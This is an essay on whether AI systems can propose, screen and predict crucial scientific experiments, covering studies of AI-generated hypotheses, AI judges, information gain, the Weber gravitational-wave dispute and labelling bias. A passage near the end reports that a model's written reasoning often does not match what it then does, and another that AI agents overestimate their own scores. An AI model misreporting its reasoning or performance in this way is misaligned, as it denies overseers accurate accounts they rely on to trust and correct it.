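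One of the 20 was an enzyme that biologists already knew. An agent noticed that the enzyme's gene was next to another gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The arrangement looked a little like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that ordinary software would have missed the repeats. Standard programs sort DNA by features listed in advance, so they pass over an oddity that isn't on the list. A human expert might spot it but can't look at billions of sequences. The team's records show that the agent read the DNA directly and recognised the repeats as unusual. The team traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

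Human scientists then ran the test by infecting *Staphylococcus* bacteria with a phage that carries ART. The cells made a lot of RNA from the repeats, in separate short pieces. This is decent evidence that the repeats do something, because such tidy pieces would be surprising if the repeats were just debris. But the result doesn't establish what the repeats do, and nobody has shown that ART edits genes.

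Outside biologists mostly accepted the pattern but disagreed about whether to call it a discovery. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said that it was preliminary and did not explain the mechanism. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thought such systems were good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a widely shared post by another biologist, who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

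Recul reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen researcher who disputes the company's claim, had kept drafts of his unpublished dissertation in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, and the company denies that its system learned from his conversations. The dispute affects how much the case shows about AI's abilities. If the agents found the pattern independently, they did what a specialist had needed doctoral research to do, but they did much less if his work somehow reached them. The repeats exist in either case, and anyone with the DNA sequence can see them.

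The history of CRISPR suggests how much may remain to be done. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987. In 2005 three groups saw that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, which suggested a defence system. In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou and his colleagues added and removed particular stretches, and the bacteria gained and lost resistance to the matching viruses. This experiment decided between theories, because changing the stretches should have made no difference if they were merely leftovers of old infections.

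With ART, the agents have reached roughly the stage of 1987, and they also have some evidence of activity. A comparable experiment would change one of the repeated units and see whether the enzyme then acts on something different. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), as revised in late October, still described the function as unknown.

### Choosing an experiment and inventing one

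All these systems worked within limits that people had set, but the limits were very different.

| | What people fixed | What the system could vary | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Growth tests on yeast | The strain and its food | To decide between hypotheses |
| Krenn's quantum programs | The parts and the target state | How the parts fit together | To produce the state |
| Krenn's detector search | The parts and the measure of noise | The layout and settings | To build a better instrument |
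| AI co-scientist | The question | The explanation | To explain a known fact |
| Robin | The disease and the laboratory | The approach, the test and the drugs | To find a treatment |
| Anthropic's agents | The enzyme family and the data | Where to look and what to report | To find something unusual |

Only Adam's experiments were meant to decide between hypotheses, and Adam had the least freedom to design its experiments. Krenn's programs, which had the most freedom in designing the apparatus, had no rival theories to test.

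Choosing from a fixed set is the easier problem because a computer can score every option. Psychologists have done this since about 2010, when Daniel Cavagnaro and his colleagues published a method for choosing the experiment that best separates rival models of the mind. One use is the study of forgetting. Suppose that, after t days, people remember either

1 / (1 + t) or 2⁻ᵗ

of what they learned. Both formulas give one half after a day. After half a day they give 67 and 71 per cent, which would be hard to tell apart. After a week they give 12.5 per cent and less than 1 per cent, so the experimenter should wait a week. Real models have adjustable constants, which makes the calculation longer but doesn't change the idea. The computer can find the best delay, but it cannot suggest scanning people's brains instead, unless somebody has put that on the list.

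Little work goes beyond such lists. King writes that present systems "rarely invent new experimental technologies", and that people largely choose their instruments and permitted actions in advance. On his scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5, only level 5 includes creating new experimental methods. His table of representative systems lists several such limitations. For example, Eve, the drug-hunting robot that followed Adam, could use only assays that people had set up, and SAMPLE, which engineers proteins, explores only spaces that people have defined.

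Krenn's work is the main exception, though even his programs only arrange familiar parts in new ways. It has spread beyond quantum optics. In 2024 his group published XLuminA, a program that designs microscopes. In simulations it rediscovered known ways of seeing details smaller than the usual limit for light, and found a new one. The group has also trained a language model to write short programs that each produce a family of quantum experiments, for any number of photons. A physicist can read such a program and see the general rule, which helps explain designs that would otherwise seem to work for no reason.

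A crucial experiment may not require this sort of invention. Meselson and Stahl did need a new way to separate molecules by density, but Wu's test of parity combined existing methods to answer a new question. A system confined to known methods could in principle have proposed Wu's test if it had noticed that nobody had done it.

A more direct route would be to have a program like Krenn's reward designs for making two theories predict different results, rather than for low noise or the right quantum state. The statisticians George Box and William Hill worked out a version of this for chemical models in 1967, and search methods are now far more powerful. But somebody has to write both theories into the simulator, along with the auxiliary hypotheses about the apparatus. That is feasible for two formulas about forgetting, but nobody could have done it for genes in 1944, because the people who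 thought genes were protein had no theory precise enough to predict how such genes would behave.

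## How well can scientists tell which AI proposals are worth running?

AI systems can now propose experiments much faster than laboratories can run them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent that it had shrunk. AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, by their own estimate, but 46 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). About 44 per cent of all respondents thought that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. These figures are the scientists' impressions, and the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

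A long list of untested ideas does little harm if people can pick out the best ones. Many scientists now also ask AI to help them choose. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a new direction often asked it what to investigate. Those with a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

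### Early comparisons of AI and human ideas

In a 2024 study, "Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?", Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked 49 researchers who work on language software to write research ideas, and had an AI system generate ideas on the same topics. Another AI model put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing where they came from. The AI ideas averaged 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference was too small to be sure of.

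The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. For "The Ideation–Execution Gap" (2025), they randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. When other researchers reviewed the papers blind, the AI ideas' scores fell much further than the human ideas' scores, and the AI's lead disappeared. The AI models in these studies are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of the quality of AI ideas today. But they suggest that experienced reviewers can misjudge an idea badly when they see only the proposal.

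### Scientists judge ideas about their own papers

A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. For each preprint, an AI model extracted the puzzle the authors set out to solve, its background and their hypotheses. The team threw out any puzzle or background that came too close to giving away the authors' answer. Then 26 other models, given only the puzzle and background, each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

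The team emailed scientists five AI-generated hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, producing 25,139 sets of ratings. The respondents resembled those who did not reply in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI.

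Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though the differences were small. The authors knew the hypotheses came from AI and did not rate any human hypotheses for comparison, so we can't conclude from the study whether AI hypotheses are better or worse. The study is more useful for understanding what makes a scientist want to pursue an idea.

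| Difference | Change in willingness to pursue (1 to 9 scale) |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis rated one point more probable | +0.31 |
| Hypothesis rated one point more feasible | +0.13 |
| Hypothesis rated one point more novel | +0.12 |
| Hypothesis closer to the author's own, by 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical | +0.13 |
| Judge the most cited in the field instead of the least cited | −0.16 |

By these figures, an idea needs about two and a half extra points of novelty to make up for one lost point of probability. Most physicists in 1956 were almost certain that parity would not fail, so the hypothesis that it does would have scored badly. But the survey was about hypotheses, not experiments, and a scientist can sensibly test a hypothesis that they think is probably false, as Lee and Yang showed when they proposed testing parity without believing that it fails.

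Some of the preference for familiar ideas may be good judgment rather than bias. The authors had already done the research and had probably found some support for their own hypotheses, so an AI hypothesis that resembled one of theirs was more likely than the others to be true.

Bao and colleagues emphasise that senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. But the gap in willingness between the least and most cited scientists is only about a sixth of a point. Most of it comes from the social sciences, where the gap is half a point. In biology it is about 0.06 points, which is too small to matter much. Senior scientists may also have less room in their plans for new ideas from any source, human or AI.

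### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

The study's title refers partly to how seldom AI models proposed a null hypothesis, the claim that some expected effect does not exist. The human authors proposed one in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did, including those that could search the web.

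One likely reason is that scientists publish few negative results, so the models learn mostly from positive ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the authors may have had preliminary data that suggested a null result. The gap is also small in absolute terms, since the human rate is below one per cent.

In crucial experiments, one of the rival theories often predicts that nothing will happen. Michelson and Morley, for example, were looking for a shift in their interference fringes, and Einstein's theory predicts none. An AI system that seldom considers that nothing might happen may leave the right theory off its list of rivals.

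### Automated judges

Scientists who do not have time to read every AI proposal could let other AI systems rate them. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and rating scale as the human authors. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any question, so they accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the variation in the authors' ratings. The experts gave weak ideas very low scores, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly changed the spread.

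The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.3 and the authors' 6.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.7 and 4.4. No human experts rated both kinds, so the judges could conceivably be right. But a model may rate another model's ideas highly because both were trained on much the same text, and a laboratory that let AI systems both propose and select its experiments would have no way of noticing this bias.

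These judges were already old by late 2026, and better ones are possible. The team trained a small model on the scientists' ratings and tested it on pairs of hypotheses. In 69 per cent of the biology pairs, it picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated more novel. General-purpose models scored 53 to 61 per cent when asked directly which of two hypotheses was better, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

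For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that pairs of conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61 per cent of the time. Those reviewers were judging whole papers, mostly in other fields, so the comparison doesn't show that the trained model is better than they are. Because the model predicts what scientists will say about an idea, it will also reproduce their mistakes. A model trained on the opinions of geneticists in 1944, for example, would have given a low score to the idea that genes are made of DNA.

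### Ten models, three or four ideas

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested whether asking several AI systems for proposals protects against the blind spots of any one of them. They had 12 models from four companies read 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and propose new hypotheses to extend each paper, ten times per model. They then measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning.

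| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between answers from the same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between answers from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in one answer from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Using ten models instead of one added less than one distinct idea, according to an estimate that counts each near-duplicate as less than a full idea. Bisht and colleagues suspect that some of this convergence comes from training models to give answers that people prefer, since people tend to prefer what is familiar.

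Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from older chat models clustered together, but that those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as varied as those of human authors. This may be compatible with what Bisht and colleagues found. Every model in their test read the same full paper, so its answers were bound to share that paper's subject and vocabulary. The test also had no human scientists for comparison, and ten people who read the same paper might also come up with only four or five distinct ideas.

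Even if AI systems are no more alike than people, scientists shouldn't treat agreement among them as robustness, since the systems may all be wrong for the same reason. Ten models recommending the same experiment may be little more informative than one.

### Can AI predict the results?

Choosing experiments would be easier if scientists could predict the results. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists and AI models two versions of a real paper's abstract, one with its result changed. The models picked the true result 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 per cent. This task is easier than planning research, because the reader only has to recognise which of two finished abstracts is more coherent.

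A harder test was to predict which of two ideas for improving AI software would work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared 25 experts, working in groups of five, with a model trained on the results of earlier papers. The model was right on 29 of 45 pairs and the experts on 22, which is about chance. Models without this training did no better than chance on the same kind of question. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that small models with such training can outperform the leading general models.

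Models and human experts perform more similarly in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14 and 26 per cent right, and human experts got about 20 per cent.

The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. When they thought an outcome could not be predicted without doing the experiment, their predictions were right about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent when they thought it could easily be predicted. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however confident they were. The experts' ability to judge this is probably more useful for deciding what to run than a few extra points of accuracy, because a scientist who knows which results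 they can predict can save laboratory time for the others.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For example, an AI agent had up to eight hours to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, which differed in one ingredient, by how much product they would yield. It could search the web and run simulations, but the rules forbade it to look up the answer. The best system averaged 0.48 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In a typical run, the agent put 64 per cent of pairs in the right order.

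The team had chosen many of these tasks partly for their difficulty, so the systems may do better on ordinary ones. The systems also worked on unpublished experiments, where most of them averaged between 0.2 and 0.4. Their success depended heavily on the question. Every system scored at least 0.89 when ranking battery liquids by conductivity, but none scored above 0.07 when ranking nearly the same liquids by the range of voltages they can withstand.

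The systems' rankings agreed with one another more (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The systems often assumed that increasing a quantity would steadily increase its effect, even where it did not. In the reports where they estimated their own score, they overestimated it by 0.2 on average, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. Letting GPT-6 Astra work about five times as long did not help. Tu and colleagues did not test human scientists, so we do not know whether specialists would have done better.

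One small contest did include a specialist. According to Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the company's AI co-scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the AI's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three drugs picked at random from the five would include both that worked 30 per cent of the time.

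Skill at predicting results helps when the aim is to find a drug that works. It helps less in choosing a crucial experiment, because an experiment isn't worth running if everyone can predict its result. The judges need to know what each theory predicts and how unsure they are about which theory is right.

### Expected information gain

Expected information gain puts a number on this. If one of two rival theories has probability p, the uncertainty about which is right, in bits, is

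H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The gain is this figure minus the average uncertainty after the experiment, with each possible result weighted by how probable it is.

For example, suppose two theories are equally likely, and a positive result has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. After either result, one theory has probability 0.9. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to H(0.9) = 0.47 bits, so the experiment provides 0.53 bits of information.

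Now suppose that the apparatus is as likely as not to be uninformative, in which case it gives positive and negative results at random. If nobody can tell when this happens, the probability of a positive result is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

under the first theory and 0.3 under the second, and the gain drops to 0.12 bits. If a separate check shows whether the apparatus worked, the gain is half of 0.53, or 0.27 bits. A good check therefore more than doubles the value of the experiment. Wu's gamma rays did this in the parity experiment, by showing whether the cobalt nuclei were lined up.

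The judges' prior probability matters even more.

| Prior for the new theory | Experiment | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Results split 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | The same, with apparatus that fails half the time and a check that reveals it | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | The same, without the check | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | Perfect | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | Results split 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.0025 |

If a community gives a new theory a prior of 0.001, it has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the theory, and no experiment can be expected to remove more than that. A result in favour of the theory would provide about 10 bits, but the judges expect one only once in a thousand times. They would expect more than 45 times as much information from an ordinary experiment on an evenly balanced question, so the most revolutionary proposal would look almost worthless to them.

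They may well be right. If their priors are accurate, 999 out of 1,000 such theories are false, and a community that tested them all would do little else. One positive result from the experiment with the 0.9 to 0.1 split would raise the new theory's probability only from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. The theory would need four independent positive results to become more likely than not.

As with parity, the calculation leaves out how much the answer matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that the theory has a 0.001 prior probability of being true, and that discovering it is true would be worth $10 billion. A perfect test is worth about $10 million, however few bits of information we expect from it, so it would be well worth running if it cost $100,000 but not if it cost $1 billion.

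Averaging the judges' opinions can also hide a good reason to run an experiment. A specialist who gives the same theory a prior of 0.1 would expect up to 0.47 bits of information from the experiment, about 40 times as much as the other judges would. The specialist may be wrong, but may also know something the others don't.

Bisht and colleagues recommend that AI scientists choose their next experiment by expected information gain. This makes sense for narrow questions, as the robot scientist Adam showed with yeast genes. It is a problem for revolutionary questions, because Bisht and colleagues also argue that a model trained on published papers learns its field's consensus as its prior. Such a model would rate tests of that consensus as low as its human judges do, and might never propose them.

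### Screening 100,000 proposals

Choosing from Sloan's pile of 100,000 proposals is a screening problem. A screen that passes 1 per cent of the bad proposals still leaves about 1,000 of them to run. If it passes 90 per cent of the good ones, it also has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting the one that matters.

Even so, this is a far better screen than anyone has shown to exist. If the scores of good and bad proposals follow bell curves of equal width, judges would have to score the good proposal above a randomly chosen bad one about 99.5 per cent of the time. The AI agents that Tu and colleagues tested put pairs of experiments in the right order 64 per cent of the time. To catch 90 per cent of good proposals, a screen that accurate would have to let through 78 per cent of the bad ones, leaving about 78,000 to run. The comparison is rough because many of those pairs were closely matched, and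 a brilliant proposal might be easier to recognise. But judges might also all be sure that such a proposal would fail.

Whether any of this matters depends on the cost per test.

| Cost per test | No screen (100,000 tests) | Weak screen (78,000 tests) | Strong screen (1,000 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 million | $78 million | $1 million |
| $1 million | $100 billion | $78 billion | $1 billion |
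| $1 billion | $100 trillion | $78 trillion | $1 trillion |

At $1,000 a test, a rich funder could run every proposal for $100 million, without asking anyone to judge them first. Google DeepMind notes that the US National Science Foundation has put the same amount towards a network of automated laboratories. At $1 million a test, running every proposal would be unaffordable, but running only those that pass the strong screen would be affordable. At $1 billion a test, even those would cost far too much.

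A second strong screen would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would cut the 1,000 bad proposals to about ten, with an 81 per cent chance of still having the good one. At a billion dollars each, running the ten would cost about as much as the James Webb Space Telescope. But the second screen would remove far fewer if the two tend to make the same mistakes, as AI systems that learned from the same papers may. If it passed half of the bad proposals, 500 would remain.

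*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI may speed up different disciplines at different rates, depending on how well they can remove bottlenecks in testing. Computers can check many mathematical proofs at almost no cost, so mathematicians hardly need to screen them for correctness. Robots can do some chemistry cheaply, but James Zou told Hall that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Money can't remove every delay, because cells take time to grow and patients in a trial may take years to show whether a treatment works.

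Cheap tests also protect against accepting a wrong result, as they did with cold fusion. If each of the 1,000 bad proposals has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false positive, about 50 of them will seem to work. At $1,000 a test, a laboratory can repeat those 50 tests, and then repeat the two or three that pass a second time, for about 5 per cent more than it has already spent. At a billion dollars a test, the first round of repeats would cost $50 billion, and scientists would probably have to argue about which of the 50 results to believe.

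## Does it matter that the proposer is a machine?

An experiment's result doesn't depend on who proposed it. In Wu's experiment, electrons mostly left the cobalt nuclei in the direction opposite to the nuclear spin, and they would have done so if a computer had proposed the test. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves in the laboratory. By the same reasoning, scientists should judge an experiment proposed by an AI system only by its result.

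This is right about the likelihood ratio, which depends on what each theory predicts and has no term for the proposer. But scientists also have to allow for mistakes. Suppose one theory makes a result certain and its rival gives it a probability of one in 1,000, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. Now add a 5 per cent chance that some unnoticed fault would produce the same result whichever theory is true. The probability of the result under the rival theory becomes

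0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051,

and the likelihood ratio drops to about 20. With a 20 per cent chance of a fault, it drops to 5. The strength of a surprising result therefore depends mostly on how likely people think a hidden fault is, and that depends partly on what they think of whoever designed, ran and analysed the experiment.

### Weber's gravitational waves

General relativity predicts that violent events in space send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber (not the philosopher who defended Meselson and Stahl's experiment) tried to detect them with large aluminium bars. He hung each bar in a vacuum, shielded it from vibration, and attached crystals that turned any remaining vibration into an electrical signal. He then looked for peaks that occurred at the same time in two bars in different places.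 To estimate how many peaks would coincide by chance, he compared one bar's record with a delayed copy of the other's.

In 1969 Weber announced that he was detecting about seven peaks a day. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, gravitational waves strong enough to cause these peaks implied that the universe would soon burn itself up, and six other detectors found nothing. But Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics agreed with him about five.

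The sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. He noticed a circularity in their arguments that he later called the experimenter's regress. To learn whether detectable waves reach the earth, physicists have to build a good detector and look. They judge whether a detector is good by whether it gives the right result, but they disagree about what the right result is. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, argues that repeating an experiment cannot settle such a dispute by itself, because the two sides will disagree about whether the repetition was competent.

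Collins had earlier studied a new kind of laser, which did not have this problem. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he recalls that anyone could tell when the laser worked, because the beam made the laboratory wall smoke. But nobody could build one from the published articles alone. One wire had to be very short, and people who had seen a working laser arranged the parts to keep it short, while people with only a circuit diagram did not. An AI system that has learned from published papers may leave out such details too. If its experiment then fails, the theory may not be at fault.

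When physicists could not judge the gravitational-wave detectors by their results, they judged the people who had built them. They told Collins that they considered an experimenter's honesty, intelligence, past failures, university and even nationality, though one admitted that "all this has very little to do with science".

### Evidence and reputation

Collins concluded that no scientific criterion could have settled the dispute over Weber's results. Allan Franklin, the historian of the parity experiments, disagrees in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*. Weber's critics exchanged their data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, which Weber could not do with his. Weber admitted to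 a programming error that produced false coincidences, and he reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart.

Collins replies that calibration need not have ended the dispute. An electrical pulse at one end of a bar might not affect the bar as a gravitational wave would, and Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the comparison. This is Duhem's point again, since the calibration depends on an auxiliary hypothesis of its own. Collins also denies that he ever called the critics irrational.

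Franklin seems to be right about 1975, by which time physicists had largely agreed that Weber was wrong. Weber could have rejected the calibration, but that would not have explained the four-hour gap. Feiten also points out that Collins's reasoning is incomplete, because physicists may have relied on reputations even though better criteria were available. But Collins is probably right about 1972, before most of these checks existed. He also seems right that somebody had to speak up, since several groups had published cautious results that could have meant either that there were no waves or that the experimenters lacked skill. In Collins's account, others became more outspoken after Richard Garwin, who had helped confirm the parity result in 1957, said plainly in print that Weber was wrong.

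*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes the middle position that a scientist's credibility can be evidence. Weber's programming error, for example, was a good reason to expect more errors. If so, scientists may reasonably consider who is behind an experiment, at least until they can check the apparatus directly.

Franklin adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the Weber case is unusual because physicists can normally calibrate an instrument without dispute. The regress is a serious problem mainly when both the effect and the apparatus are new. A revolutionary experiment proposed by an AI system could easily involve both.

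Such disputes can still end well. About half a dozen later claims to have detected gravitational waves also failed. When a signal appeared in September 2015, Collins at first took it for another false alarm, but within three days he was convinced. Two detectors 3,000 kilometres apart had recorded almost the same signal, and its shape matched what Einstein's theory predicts for two merging black holes.

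### Judging a machine's reliability

Most of the criteria physicists described to Collins do not apply to an AI system, which has no nationality or career. Companies also replace their models every few months, so one model's successes are uncertain evidence about the next. But researchers can test a model on thousands of experiments whose results they already know, far more than any scientist would agree to. That track record would be better evidence than affiliation with a famous university, if the test experiments resemble the proposed one.

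Scientists can also ask a model for its reasoning, but the answer may mislead them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's written reasoning often does not match what it then does. People can be wrong about their own reasons too. It matters more whether others can check the argument, as physicists could check Lee and Yang's claim that nobody had tested parity in weak decays.

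In some ways an AI system is easier to question than a person. It will answer any number of questions from any number of people, whereas Newton told critics who could not repeat his experiment that they had the wrong prisms. But an AI system may be too agreeable, or may defend a bad idea fluently. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, interviewed four specialists in quantum science and technology. All four wanted a partner that would criticise and push back, and wanted people to keep the final judgment. One, an engineer, complained that AI "believes 100% in what is written", although papers contain errors. Four interviews are too few to show how common these opinions are.

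Careless scientists can lose their reputations or jobs, which gives other people some reason to trust those who still have both. An AI system has nothing comparable to lose, so a person or company has to answer for its mistakes. That helps only if the person can judge the work. If nobody in a laboratory understands an experiment's assumptions, a biologist there who signs off on it is vouching for work they have not checked.

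The number of experiments matters as well. Franklin describes how particle physicists in the 1960s looked for new particles as bumps on a graph. At first they accepted a bump three standard deviations above the background, which chance produces in 0.27 per cent of cases. After somebody pointed out how many graphs they were plotting each year, they raised the threshold to four standard deviations, or 0.0064 per cent. If laboratories ran 100,000 AI-proposed experiments looking for effects that do not exist, chance would produce about 270 positive results at the old threshold and six at the new one.

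When laboratories test an AI system's proposals by the thousand, some tests will give false positives, so it would be reasonable to demand stronger evidence for each result. But proposals that nobody tests can't produce false positives. If the system makes 100,000 proposals and a laboratory runs one, chosen in advance, the other 99,999 are no reason to doubt the result. A stricter standard also would not prevent errors caused by faulty apparatus, such as the loose cable behind OPERA's six-standard-deviation result.

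### How labels change judgments

Researchers have tested whether people judge the same work differently when they think AI produced it. Few of these studies are about how scientists judge research, and none of those described below are about proposed experiments.

In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with machine-learning expertise read three versions of a paper's abstract: the authors' original, one edited by an AI model and one the model wrote from scratch. In part of the study, readers had to guess how much AI was involved. They were confident but unreliable, and their guesses still affected how clear and credible they found the text. The edited abstracts got the best ratings and the fully AI-written ones the worst. The model was small and already old, so the result is better evidence of how readers react than of how well AI writes now.

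Labelling a text as AI-written may also make people work harder on it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), specialists edited AI-written abstracts. Reviewers then accepted 77 per cent of the abstracts whose editors had known that AI wrote the original, and 71 per cent of those whose editors had not. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) took 150 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and changed only the section disclosing AI use. The disclosures ranged from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI systems wrote 23,652 reviews of these versions.

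| What the statement described | Effect on ratings compared with "no AI" |
|---|---|
| Help with writing, code or research | No significant change from any reviewer |
| An AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step | Significantly lower from three of the six |
| AI did everything | Lower on average from all six |

Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer chooses the papers. Where the penalty was significant, replacing one accepted paper's statement with the one about an AI agent raised the paper's chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points more than a second reading alone would have.

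These reviewers were machines, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The nearest evidence they cite comes from real peer review, where human reviewers rated weak papers lower if they contained detectable AI text but rated strong papers the same with or without it. This is reassuring for good work, but weak papers with AI text may differ from other weak papers in ways the comparison missed.

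A penalty for AI involvement can be fair when readers cannot check the work from the paper. For example, they cannot tell whether somebody cleaned the glassware, so they may reasonably want to know who was in charge. The origin of a derivation should hardly matter, because readers can check it themselves.

However, readers often don't have this information. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025, journals published about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a survey of 777 researchers in which possible reasons for not disclosing included believing that the use was appropriate and feeling that it had become normal. Authors who expect to be penalized for disclosing AI use have another reason not to.

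### Trusting a machine too much

Trusting a machine too much can be as serious a mistake as trusting it too little. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Many radiologists followed the wrong suggestions even though they could see the images themselves. The least experienced graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

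Scientists might judge a crucial experiment better than radiologists judge scans, because they have more time to argue over a discovery than radiologists have to read each scan. They might also do worse, because nobody knows what a revolutionary result should look like, whereas radiologists can recognize a tumour.

Studies of the public give mixed results. The Debrief reports on an experiment in which more than 400 people rated social media posts about science. An AI label made false posts more believable and true ones less so. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message about public policy as AI-generated did not change how persuasive it was. Neither study provides much evidence about specialists, but both suggest that a label is a poor substitute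 for checking the claims.

A good explanation can also persuade people too easily. Abram points out that theorists quickly proposed explanations for OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos and for LK-99, a material that a Korean team announced in 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor. Both results were wrong. Theorists needed days or weeks to produce these explanations, while an AI system could write dozens in an hour. A plausible explanation is therefore weaker evidence for a surprising result than it used to be.

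### Checking a proof and checking a sample

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI model ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it nonstop at a line a second would take more than six months. Yet "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof the day after its release, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed it by computer ("Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

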